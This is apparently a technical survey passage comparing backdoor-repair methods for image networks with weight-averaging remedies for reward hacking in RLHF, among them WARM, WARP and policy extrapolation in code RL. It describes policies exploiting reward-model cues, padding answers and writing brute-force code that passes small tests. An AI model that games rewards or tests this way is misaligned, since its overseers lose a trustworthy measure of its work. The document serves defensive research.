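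| Repair | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, ImageNet100 | Accuracy, ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 93.2% | 81.2% | 82.9% |
| Path repair | 73.8% | 93.2% | 83.3% | 85.0% |
| FT-SAM | 32.9% | 92.8% | 42.7% | 83.7% |
| SAU | 5.6% | 89.6% | 4.2% | 73.6% |
| TSC | 5.5% | 90.5% | 4.2% | 78.7% |

TSC brought attack success below 15% in all 32 cases. SAU reduced attack success about as much on average but left the models less accurate, especially on ImageNet100. TSC also worked on CLIP's image encoder, where path repair had failed, cutting attack success to between 0.3% and 1.5%. However, CLIP's accuracy at classifying food photographs without task-specific training fell from 67.7% to 61.7%.

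Peng and colleagues also tested TSC against an attacker who trains a curve of backdoored networks and releases one endpoint, and it still worked. Their main comparison didn't include relearning, though SAU's results suggest that it should have. When Zhu, Wei and colleagues tested models repaired with SAU, the average attack success rate rose from 10.8% after repair to 77.7% after relearning.

### Other triggers for the same backdoor

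A repair can also remove one trigger while others still work. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (March 2026), Abad, Franch and colleagues looked for alternative triggers, which are small image changes that differ from the original trigger but push the network's internal features in the same direction. Their search requires the network's weights and produces a different change for each image.

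They repaired CIFAR-10 networks with BAN, which fine-tunes a network while disturbing its neurons, and with NAD, which had outperformed path repair in earlier tests. After BAN, the original triggers worked 9% to 21% of the time, and the alternative triggers worked 74% to 87% of the time. After NAD, the original triggers worked 8% to 10% of the time, and the alternatives worked 63% to 85%.

Abad and colleagues fine-tuned networks on images with the original trigger and correct labels, much as in exact purification. This usually stopped the original trigger, but alternative triggers often still worked. Exact purification's good result in the relearning test therefore applies only to the trigger used in the purification.

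Abad and colleagues showed that the original triggers rarely work on clean networks, but they don't report a control showing how often their search for alternative triggers succeeds there. Zhu, Liang and Wu fooled clean CIFAR-10 networks 85.0% of the time with a related method, so some of the alternative triggers may be ordinary adversarial examples. Pushing features in the backdoor's direction doesn't rule out this possibility, because that direction may partly represent the attacker's chosen class.

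### What a convincing test would include

A stronger test of a repair would combine several measurements:

- *Relearning.* Train the repaired network on a few poisoned examples, and do the same with a clean network and an exactly purified one. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that a backdoor returned strongly in pruned vision-language models after as few as 50 poisoned samples. Its comparison doesn't list a clean model, which might also learn the backdoor from 50 samples.
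- *Interpolation.* Measure attack success between the repaired and backdoored networks, as well as at the repaired one.
- *Changed triggers.* Search for altered and alternative triggers with the same effort on repaired and clean networks, and count only the difference as evidence of a remaining backdoor.
- *Varied attacks.* Include triggers that resemble ordinary features and an attacker who knows the repair method. Choose the settings without using the real trigger.
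- *Accuracy by class.* *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) warns that overall accuracy can hide losses in particular classes. With ten equally common classes, a 20-point loss in one lowers the overall score by only two points.

Most of these tests require a known trigger, so researchers can run them on backdoors they planted, but a defender with a suspect model usually can't. The defender could instead plant a backdoor in a similar clean model, apply the chosen repair, and run the tests on that model. Passing would be evidence for the repair method, but the unknown backdoor might still behave differently.

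## Averaging reward models against reward hacking

Averaging several models weakens a backdoor that only one of them contains. It can also weaken accidental flaws in reward models, which vary from one training run to the next. In *WARM* (weight averaged reward models), Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) proposed this as a defense against reward hacking.

### Why a single reward model is exploitable

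For each labeled pair of responses to a prompt x, training a reward model r lowers the loss

−log σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two scores widens, whatever causes the gap. If the better summaries in the data happen to contain more bullet points, the model can learn to reward bullet points.

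Some labels are also wrong or disputable. Ramé and colleagues cite an agreement rate of only 72.6% among the people who labeled data for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. A reward model can fit a wrong label by memorizing incidental details of the two responses being compared, and those details then affect how it scores other responses.

Reinforcement learning can turn a small error in a reward model into a large one. Suppose a reward model gives a summary 1 point for each important fact and, mistakenly, 0.5 points for each bullet point. If no summary in the training data has more than two bullet points, the error on that data never exceeds 1 point. But a policy can learn to write twenty bullet points, which earns 10 points without adding a fact. An accuracy test on pairs of summaries like those in the training data would barely show the problem.

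### How WARM works

WARM has three steps:

1. *Prepare a shared start.* Take a language model already fine-tuned for the task and add a final layer that turns its internal features into a score. Train that layer alone first, so that every reward model starts with the same one.
2. *Fine-tune several copies.* Train them all on the same preference data, but vary the order of the data, the learning rate and the dropout rate. Copies can also start from different checkpoints of the task fine-tuning.
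3. *Average the weights.* The result, φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M)/M, is the only reward model that reinforcement learning uses.

The shared pre-training keeps the models close enough to merge, while the varied settings give them different errors. Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging checkpoints from a single reward-model run, which takes less training compute. This worked less well because early checkpoints were less accurate and late ones were too similar to one another.

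For the main experiments, the researchers trained ten reward models and ranked them by accuracy on 92,000 pairs of summaries from policies that had not supplied the training data. They then averaged the best two, the best six or all ten.

### Why the averaged model scores like an ensemble

A prediction ensemble runs several reward models on each response and averages their scores. WARM averages the models' weights and runs the single resulting model. When the models' weights are close together, the two methods give nearly the same score.

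To see why, let φ̄ be the midpoint between two reward models, so that their weights are φ̄ + d and φ̄ − d. For small d, their scores on a given response are roughly

r(φ̄ + d) ≈ r(φ̄) + d·∇r + ½dᵀHd

r(φ̄ − d) ≈ r(φ̄) − d·∇r + ½dᵀHd

Here ∇r and H are the slope and curvature of the score with respect to the weights at φ̄. The slope terms cancel in the average, which leaves r(φ̄) + ½dᵀHd. The ensemble's score therefore differs from the averaged model's only by the curvature term, and halving the distance between the models cuts that difference to a quarter.

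An ensemble is more reliable than one model because its models' errors partly cancel. If one model scores a response 2 points too high and another scores it 1 point too low, their average is 0.5 points too high. By the approximation above, WARM should get a similar benefit.

Ramé and colleagues tested this on pairs of reward models. Weight averaging and ensembling were almost equally accurate on the unfamiliar summaries, and both usually beat the average of the two models' separate accuracies. But the gains were small, and every accuracy was close to 76%.

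### Cues that only one run learns

The methods differ more when the models are further apart. Ramé and colleagues analyze a simplified two-stage reward model. The first stage detects cues in a response, and the second sets how much each cue adds to the score. Each training run learns a given cue with probability p, and if it doesn't, both stages have a zero for that cue.

An ensemble multiplies the stages within each model and then averages the results, so with many models the cue's weight in the score is p. WARM averages each stage across the models before multiplying, so the cue's weight is p × p = p².

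Suppose five runs all learn to reward accurate summaries. Each run also learns one accidental cue that the others miss, such as bullet points or a polite closing line. Within a run, every learned cue is worth 1 point.

| Reward | Accuracy | One accidental cue | All five accidental cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 1 for its own, 0 for the others | 1 |
| Ensemble of five | 1 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 1 |
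| Weight average of five | 1 | (1/5)² = 0.04 | 0.2 |

An inaccurate summary containing all five accidental cues scores as high as an accurate summary with none under the ensemble, but only a fifth as high under WARM. The cause is the same as in the two-layer backdoor example, where halving the changes to both layers cut their product to a quarter.

This argument assumes that cues don't overlap and that each run learns a cue completely or not at all. It also applies to useful cues. If only one run had learned to notice a subtle factual error, WARM would shrink that ability to 0.04.

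Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels to test whether weight averaging removes more memorization than ensembling does. It should, because different runs should memorize different details to fit the wrong labels. The weight average agreed with the swapped labels less often than an ensemble of the same two models did. It was also slightly less accurate on the correctly labeled training pairs, but more accurate on the unfamiliar summaries. Less memorization would produce this pattern, although the differences were at most about six percentage points on the swapped labels and two on the unfamiliar summaries.

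### Results on summarization

The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts. The reward models were small versions of PaLM, a Google language model, and a large version supplied the preference labels. To measure the results, Ramé and colleagues used a separate, larger reward model to give each summary a control score, and had the large PaLM model that had labeled the training data judge pairs of summaries.

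They first tested best-of-n selection, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With up to 1,000 summaries per post, WARM's choices beat a randomly chosen summary up to 92.5% of the time. No other reward they tried, including the best single models and a two-model ensemble, picked summaries that beat the six-model WARM's. This held with clean labels and with 25% of them swapped.

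Best-of-n selection changes the policy's behavior relatively little. Its KL divergence from the original policy is about log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 when n is 1,000. In reinforcement learning with clean labels, the divergence reached the hundreds, and reward hacking became obvious. The control score rose and then collapsed. WARM raised the peak and delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

After 3,500 training steps, the policy trained with six-model WARM beat its starting point 99.8% of the time and beat a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. Averaging all ten models delayed reward hacking further but didn't raise peak performance, perhaps because the four additional models were less accurate. WARM worked best with a weaker KL penalty than a single reward model needed, so the policy could move further from its starting point before the reward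 became unreliable.

The judge used for the 79.4% figure had also supplied the training labels, so the test would count any bias in its judgments as quality. The result is good evidence that WARM reduces errors in learning those labels, but it can't reveal errors in the judge's own preferences.

### Cost and performance compared with ensembles

Ensembling and WARM both require training several reward models. After training, a six-model ensemble has to store and run all six, while WARM stores and runs one. The saving is large in reinforcement learning, where the reward model scores many responses.

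The performance comparison is less complete. Two-model WARM outperformed a two-model ensemble in both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, but Ramé and colleagues did not test larger ensembles because of the computation required. Some of six-model WARM's lead over the ensemble may therefore come from having more models. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) uses both methods as baselines, but it also gives WARM more models, six compared with five for the ensembles.

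Ensembles can also combine reward models from different pre-training runs, which WARM can't do because weight averaging needs shared pre-training. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that such ensembles generalized better than ones whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

Disagreement among an ensemble's members can be a sign that a score may be unreliable. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine their scores: take the mean, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. If three models give a response scores of 1, 4 and 4, the mean is 3 and the lowest score is 1. The variance is 2, so subtracting half of it from the mean gives 2. WARM produces a single score and no measure of disagreement.

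More cautious ways of combining reward models don't always make the reward more accurate. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested five-model ensembles on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which the better answer is known. Using the mean score identified the better answer 84.8% of the time, applying a variance penalty 84.0%, and using the lowest score 82.4%, compared with 82.9% for a single model. But these figures measure how well a reward ranks fixed responses, and a cautious rule could still be harder for a policy to exploit.

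### Biases that all the models share

Averaging reward models doesn't weaken an error they all make, just as averaging models doesn't weaken a backdoor they all contain. If three reward models all give 4 points to a padded summary that deserves 1, the mean and the lowest score are both 4, and the variance is zero. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about panels of judges, whose disagreement can reveal individual errors but not shared ones.

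WARM has this limit too, because a cue found in every run has p = 1, so p² is also 1. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each reward model relies mainly on length, the averaged model probably will as well. Eisenstein and colleagues found several kinds of reward hacking that ensembles didn't stop, even when the members came from different pre-training runs, because they all made similar errors.

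In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested WARM against a bias shared by the reward models it averages. They trained a policy to write good responses that mentioned "AI" and worse ones that didn't, then had GPT-4.1 rank its responses for quality. Only the preferred response contained the keyword in 41.2% of the resulting preference pairs, and only the rejected response did in 0.1%. Any reward model trained on this data could easily learn to reward the keyword itself.

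They then continued training the policy with three kinds of reward model designed to resist reward hacking. InfoRM is meant to filter irrelevant information out of the reward model's internal features, and RRM adds training pairs meant to separate real quality from accidental cues. The table shows the highest share of each policy's responses that contained the keyword and the win rate the policy reached against the starting policy. The keyword share began at 19.4%.

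| Reward model | Responses with the keyword | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | Above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

WARM gave no protection here, since the keyword rate reached 100% both with it and with an ordinary reward model. The other two limited the bias, but their policies improved much less. The reward models were only part of the problem. Even when Hahm and colleagues used independent reward models that didn't favor the keyword, best-of-n selection made it more frequent, because the policy's better responses were the ones that contained it.

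### How averaging compares with other remedies

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) groups WARM with ensembles as one family of remedies, and lists length control, causal methods and Bayesian methods as others. Few studies test WARM directly against the alternatives.

The broadest direct comparison comes from Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, and built WARM from five reward models. Their own method, PAR, keeps a single reward model but limits how much a high score can earn:

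reward = σ(score − score of a reference response)

A response that scores 2 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.88, and one that scores 10 points above it gets almost 1, so the policy gains little from extreme scores. Another method, Minmax, rescales each score using the lowest and highest scores seen so far. LSC uses the logarithm of a function like PAR's.

The table shows results after one pass through the training prompts. The length-adjusted win rate is against the starting policy, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

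| Method | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| No remedy | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| LSC | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Minmax | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

WARM prevented the collapse that occurred without a remedy, while four other methods had win rates below 0.1%. But PAR and Minmax did better and required training only one reward model. The KL penalty in this comparison was very weak, and Fu and colleagues found that strengthening it also reduced reward hacking, so a careful developer would get a better result even without a remedy. PAR changes only how training uses the score, so it could also be applied to a WARM score, but the comparison tested each method separately.

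InfoRM has done well against reward model ensembles in ordinary training. In one set of comparisons in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a policy trained with InfoRM won 34.8% of the time against a policy trained on an ensemble's mean score, lost 22.0%, and tied the rest. Against a policy trained on the ensemble's lowest score, it won 46.2% and lost 17.6%.

Sun and colleagues' reward model, PURM, gives each response a range of likely scores instead of one number. It treats a score as uncertain when its range overlaps heavily with those of other responses, and training subtracts a penalty for that uncertainty from the reward. Policies trained this way kept improving for longer than policies trained with an ordinary reward model, and they reached a higher peak win rate than policies trained with five-model ensembles. The experiments didn't compare PURM with WARM.

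PURM can't detect a consistent bias either. When Sun and colleagues reversed some of the training labels, its uncertainty rose until half were reversed, then fell. With most labels reversed, the model became confident in the wrong preference.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built RewardHackBench, which pairs 1,203 sound responses with flawed versions, and tested eight public reward models on most of the pairs. The models scored the sound response higher 67.5% to 84.1% of the time, but each did worse on some kinds of flaw. When the flawed response left out necessary caveats, one model scored the sound response higher only 21.4% of the time, and none exceeded 77.1%. Reward models from different developers can evidently share a weakness, though not to the same degree, and a developer who knows what the shared weakness looks like can target it directly.

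Liu and colleagues' repair, HARVE, finds the directions in a reward model's internal features that separate flawed responses from sound ones, then removes those directions from the final scoring layer. SubSafe-Merge applies the same kind of projection to task vectors. HARVE raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by 21.1 percentage points on average, 13.7 points more than the better of two fine-tuning methods. Liu and colleagues didn't compare it with weight averaging or train a policy on the repaired models in these tests, so it is unclear how much reward hacking it would prevent.

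Removing one bias can also push a policy toward another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this reward bias substitution, in a paper of the same name. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a penalty for long responses, and its responses became shorter. But the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither change appeared without the length penalty.

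Tests of the reward model on fixed responses can miss this kind of failure, because the new bias may appear only after a policy has trained on the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published remedies and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule it out. They recommend measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the trained policy's answers. WARM could have the same problem, because a policy that gains less from cues specific to one run may rely more on cues that every run shares. Lamparth and colleagues' length-penalty experiment used a single reward model, so it doesn't test this.

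## Averaging policies against reward hacking

Developers can also average policies instead of the reward models that score them. Reinforcement learning raises a policy's reward by moving it away from its starting model. The further the policy moves, the more earlier knowledge it tends to lose and the more opportunity it has to exploit errors in the reward. Averaging a trained policy with other policies, or with its starting model, can improve the trade-off between reward and distance from the starting point. The evidence that averaging reduces reward hacking is much weaker.

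### More reward or less hacking

The reference model in the KL penalty, normally the starting model, is often called the anchor. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that staying near the anchor keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained to score. If the policy moves further away, it may produce gibberish that earns a high reward.

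Researchers usually compare methods by plotting reward against KL divergence from the starting model. If one policy reaches a reward of 2 at a divergence of 20 and another reaches it only at 40, the first has the better trade-off. But the reward in these plots usually comes from the reward model used in training, so a policy that hacks that model can also look better.

A plot of reward against KL can show that averaging policies earns more reward at a given KL, but showing that it reduces reward hacking requires a better measure of quality, such as human judgments or tests that the policy wasn't trained on. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) call the training score the proxy reward and the ideal score the gold reward. They combine models' outputs rather than their weights, and use a small sample of gold rewards to decide how much each model should count.

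### Averaging the models from before and after training

Models can lose earlier abilities when trained on human preferences, a loss called the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured it in OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts and was then trained on the response to each prompt that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, scores for translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

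Lin and colleagues then interpolated between the model's weights before and after this training, as a developer can do to restore refusals after fine-tuning. They compared this with stopping training early, penalizing changes to the weights, training with LoRA, and training the model to imitate its earlier outputs. At the same reward, averaging preserved more of the earlier abilities than nearly all the alternatives. It also beat KL penalties of three strengths in a separate test with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

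Replaying pre-training data during training did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. The largest replay set, about 1.6 billion tokens, was about a thousandth of the pre-training data, so it may have covered some abilities poorly.

These experiments tested a version of the first claim, measuring lost abilities instead of KL divergence. The reward still came from a reward model, so the experiments don't show whether the averaged policy exploited that model less.

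### A different ratio for each group of layers

Lin and colleagues also tried averaging only part of the network. They divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers with the starting model raised both the reward and the scores for earlier abilities.

Their explanation is that early layers capture basic features, such as word meanings, which are useful both for conversation and for the other tasks. The two models may rely on different features for the same purpose, and their average can use both sets, which are less likely to fail together. They prove a version of this for a simple classifier, where averaging gives no benefit if the two tasks have no classes in common.

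Heterogeneous model averaging builds on this result by giving each group of layers its own ratio:

θ_average,k = (1 − αₖ)θ_before,k + αₖθ_after,k

The ratios must average to a chosen value, α. If α is 0.4, for example, the three groups could have ratios of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. To choose the ratios, Lin and colleagues collect about 2,000 high-reward responses from the trained policy and look for the ratios that make those responses most likely. This requires no data for the abilities they want to preserve.

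The method had a better trade-off than plain averaging with all three training algorithms tested. Dividing the network into six or nine groups raised the reward further but lowered reading comprehension, probably because the extra ratios overfitted the reward.

They also applied the method to two public chat models and had GPT-4 compare the answers with its own. The last three columns are scores out of 100.

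| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| Zephyr-7B-β, averaged | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma, averaged | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

Every score rose slightly. The win rates are some evidence that averaging didn't reduce quality, but this test didn't include plain averaging, so it doesn't show that separate ratios helped.

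These results use α = 0.2, which Lin and colleagues recommend because it reduced forgetting without lowering the reward. Under their formula, this setting keeps only a fifth of the change made by training, so it is surprising that the reward did not fall. Their experiments may instead have used α for the starting model's share.

### WARP's three steps

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) averages policies at three points in training. It is a companion to WARM, which averages reward models.

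*A moving anchor.* Instead of the fixed starting model, WARP uses a moving average of the policy's own weights as the anchor, updated after every training step:

θ_anchor ← (1 − μ)θ_anchor + μθ_policy

With μ = 0.01, the anchor trails a steadily moving policy by about 100 steps. The penalty therefore limits how quickly the policy changes more than how far it eventually moves. Averaging over many steps also smooths out noise, so the anchor is often a better model than the latest policy, and the penalty pulls the policy toward good responses.

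*Spherical merging.* WARP trains several policies from the same starting model, each with its own anchor, and merges their task vectors with SLERP. For two task vectors δ₁ and δ₂ at an angle Ω, an equal merge is

θ_merged = θ_start + [sin(Ω/2)/sin Ω](δ₁ + δ₂)

The policies differed only in the order of their training prompts, but their task vectors were almost at right angles. At that angle, plain averaging shortens the merged vector, while SLERP preserves its length. In the experiments, SLERP gave a higher reward than either policy and slightly raised KL, while plain averaging mainly lowered KL.

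*Interpolation toward the start.* The last step moves the merged policy part of the way back toward the starting model, keeping a fraction η of its change. Lowering η reduced KL proportionally more than it reduced reward. For example, if the merged policy had gained 10 points of reward at a KL of 100, halving η might leave 7 points at a KL of 45. Ramé and colleagues prove that KL falls at least in proportion to η if the network behaves almost linearly in its weights. They have no similar proof for reward and rely on experimental results.

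The cycle then repeats, usually from the policy at η = 0.3. This policy keeps some of the reward but is still close to the starting point, so the next round begins with a better trade-off than the first. Progress is faster with a larger η. In one test, starting the second round from η = 0.5 worked better at high KL, while 0.3 worked better below a KL of about 65.

Other researchers have used the moving anchor. *BOND* (2024) used one to train Gemma chat models, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) also use one in reinforcement learning. Chegini (2024), in *Model Soup for Better RLHF*, used an average of several models as the anchor. The policy could then move further and earn more reward, and it beat ordinary PPO on two chat benchmarks.

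### WARP on Gemma

Ramé and colleagues trained Gemma 7B on conversation prompts. Without a KL penalty, the policy reached a KL of 200 in about 1,000 steps, largely by hacking the reward. With a fixed anchor, the reward rose no higher than about −0.62 under a strong penalty and about −0.46 under a weaker one (higher is better). With the moving anchor, the reward matched that of the weaker penalty at low KL and later exceeded it.

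The other two steps improved the trade-off further. Policies interpolated from the merged model earned more reward at a given KL than the individual policies had at any point in training, and merging up to five policies helped more. Interpolating a single policy toward its starting point gained much less. Averaging checkpoints from one run before interpolating didn't help, so the benefit seems to depend on merging policies from independent runs.

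Each of five rounds also improved on the one before, though by less each time. But later rounds built on much more training. By the end of the third round, WARP had used about 46,000 steps across six runs, compared with 9,000 for a single policy.

All these results concern reward at a given KL. Ramé and colleagues trained with the largest reward model they had, so they could not use a stronger one to check for hacking, as they had for WARM. The nearest substitute is a set of side-by-side comparisons with other companies' models. An answer gained 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points if it was slightly better, better or much better than the other model's, and lost the same amount if it was slightly worse, worse or much worse.

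| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One policy, moving anchor | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Up to the third round, the extra reward came with better answers. After that, the reward at a given KL kept improving but the comparison scores didn't. This could be an early sign of hacking, or the remaining gains may have been too small to detect. The comparisons also don't match policies by reward, so they can't show whether WARP hacks less than a single policy that earns the same reward.

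At the same KL from the starting model, the third round's policies wrote longer answers than the first round's, which Ramé and colleagues attribute to reward models' preference for length. This kind of hacking got worse without an increase in KL, so KL is an unreliable measure of hacking. Averaging may not help much here because all the policies learn from the same reward model and can learn to exploit the same error.

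Training the policies with different rewards did help. Ramé and colleagues trained one policy with a length penalty and another without, then merged them. The merged policy had less length bias and a better trade-off between reward and KL. They didn't check whether another bias had replaced the preference for length, as happened when Lamparth and colleagues penalized long responses.

WARP also beat Gemma 1.1 on six standard benchmarks. It scored 66.8% on GSM8K (Gemma 1.1 scored 55.6%), 50.0% on a programming test (46.9%), and 57.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (56.4%). These results suggest that training didn't damage the model's other skills. They don't isolate the effect of averaging, because Google trained Gemma 1.1 with a different algorithm, the one from *BOND*, and there are no benchmark scores for a single policy trained in the same way as WARP's.

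### Weight directions in reinforcement learning for code

Much current reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards, which are based on checks a program can run, such as whether code passes a set of tests. Policies can hack these rewards too. For example, a policy may write code that tries every possible answer, which can pass tests with small inputs but run far too slowly on large ones.

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) studied this case at Meta in *Correctness vs Efficiency*. They trained separate policies from the same starting model, using rewards of different strictness. The loosest reward used only tests with inputs under 100 characters, and the strictest used every test. They ran the experiment on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They didn't use a KL penalty, so WARP's moving anchor would have had no effect.

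They then graded all the policies on the full tests of a separate benchmark. This is directly relevant to hacking because the full tests catch slow programs that the loose reward accepts. On hard problems, policies trained with stricter rewards wrote fewer programs that exceeded time or memory limits, but more that gave wrong answers. The share of problems solved hardly changed.

The same trade-off appeared along the line between a loosely trained policy and a strictly trained one:

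θ(α) = θ_loose + α(θ_strict − θ_loose)

Values of α between 0 and 1 interpolate between the policies, and values outside that range extrapolate beyond them. For example, if a weight is 1.0 in the loose policy and 1.4 in the strict one, it is 1.2 at α = 0.5 and 1.8 at α = 2.

Averaging the two policies gave behavior between the two, so it only diluted the reward hacking. Extrapolating past the strict policy reduced hacking further than training had. This is much like strengthening a backdoor and then subtracting it, since the loose reward strengthens the unwanted behavior and the extrapolation subtracts it.

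Moving along the line could also make the policy worse in several ways:

- Below α = 0, it wrote even more programs that ran out of time or memory than the loose policy did.
- Above α = 1, it gave more wrong answers than the strict policy.
- At extreme values in either direction, it often ran out of tokens before producing a usable program, and it solved fewer problems.

The 32-billion-parameter model with access to a Python tool solved nearly the same share of hard problems for α from −0.5 to 1.5. This range was narrower for the smaller model. Even when the average was flat, the set of problems solved varied widely, with 47.2% of the hard problems solvable at some values of α but not at others.

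Extrapolation also made correct programs faster. On 141 problems that both the α = 2 policy and the strict policy solved, the α = 2 policy's programs ran 1.14 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27). The speedup was 1.30 on problems where the strict policy's program took more than a second. That figure is probably too high, because choosing problems on which the strict policy happened to be slow favors the other policy.

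Exceeding a limit is an imperfect sign of hacking, because a slow program may also be wrong. When Zheng and colleagues gave the failed programs 100 times as much time, only 16% to 40% passed every test. The trade-off between slow programs and wrong answers remained after they reclassified the programs they found to be wrong.

To use this method, a developer must know what the hack is and have a reward that penalizes it. A developer with such a reward can train on it directly, so extrapolation mainly helps by going further without more training. Extrapolation reduced one kind of hacking in competitive programming but didn't increase the number of problems solved, and other hacks may not follow such a simple direction. In a preliminary test, Zheng and colleagues interpolated between a policy that was better on its first attempt and one that was better over many attempts. The behavior changed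 smoothly between the two, but extrapolating added little.
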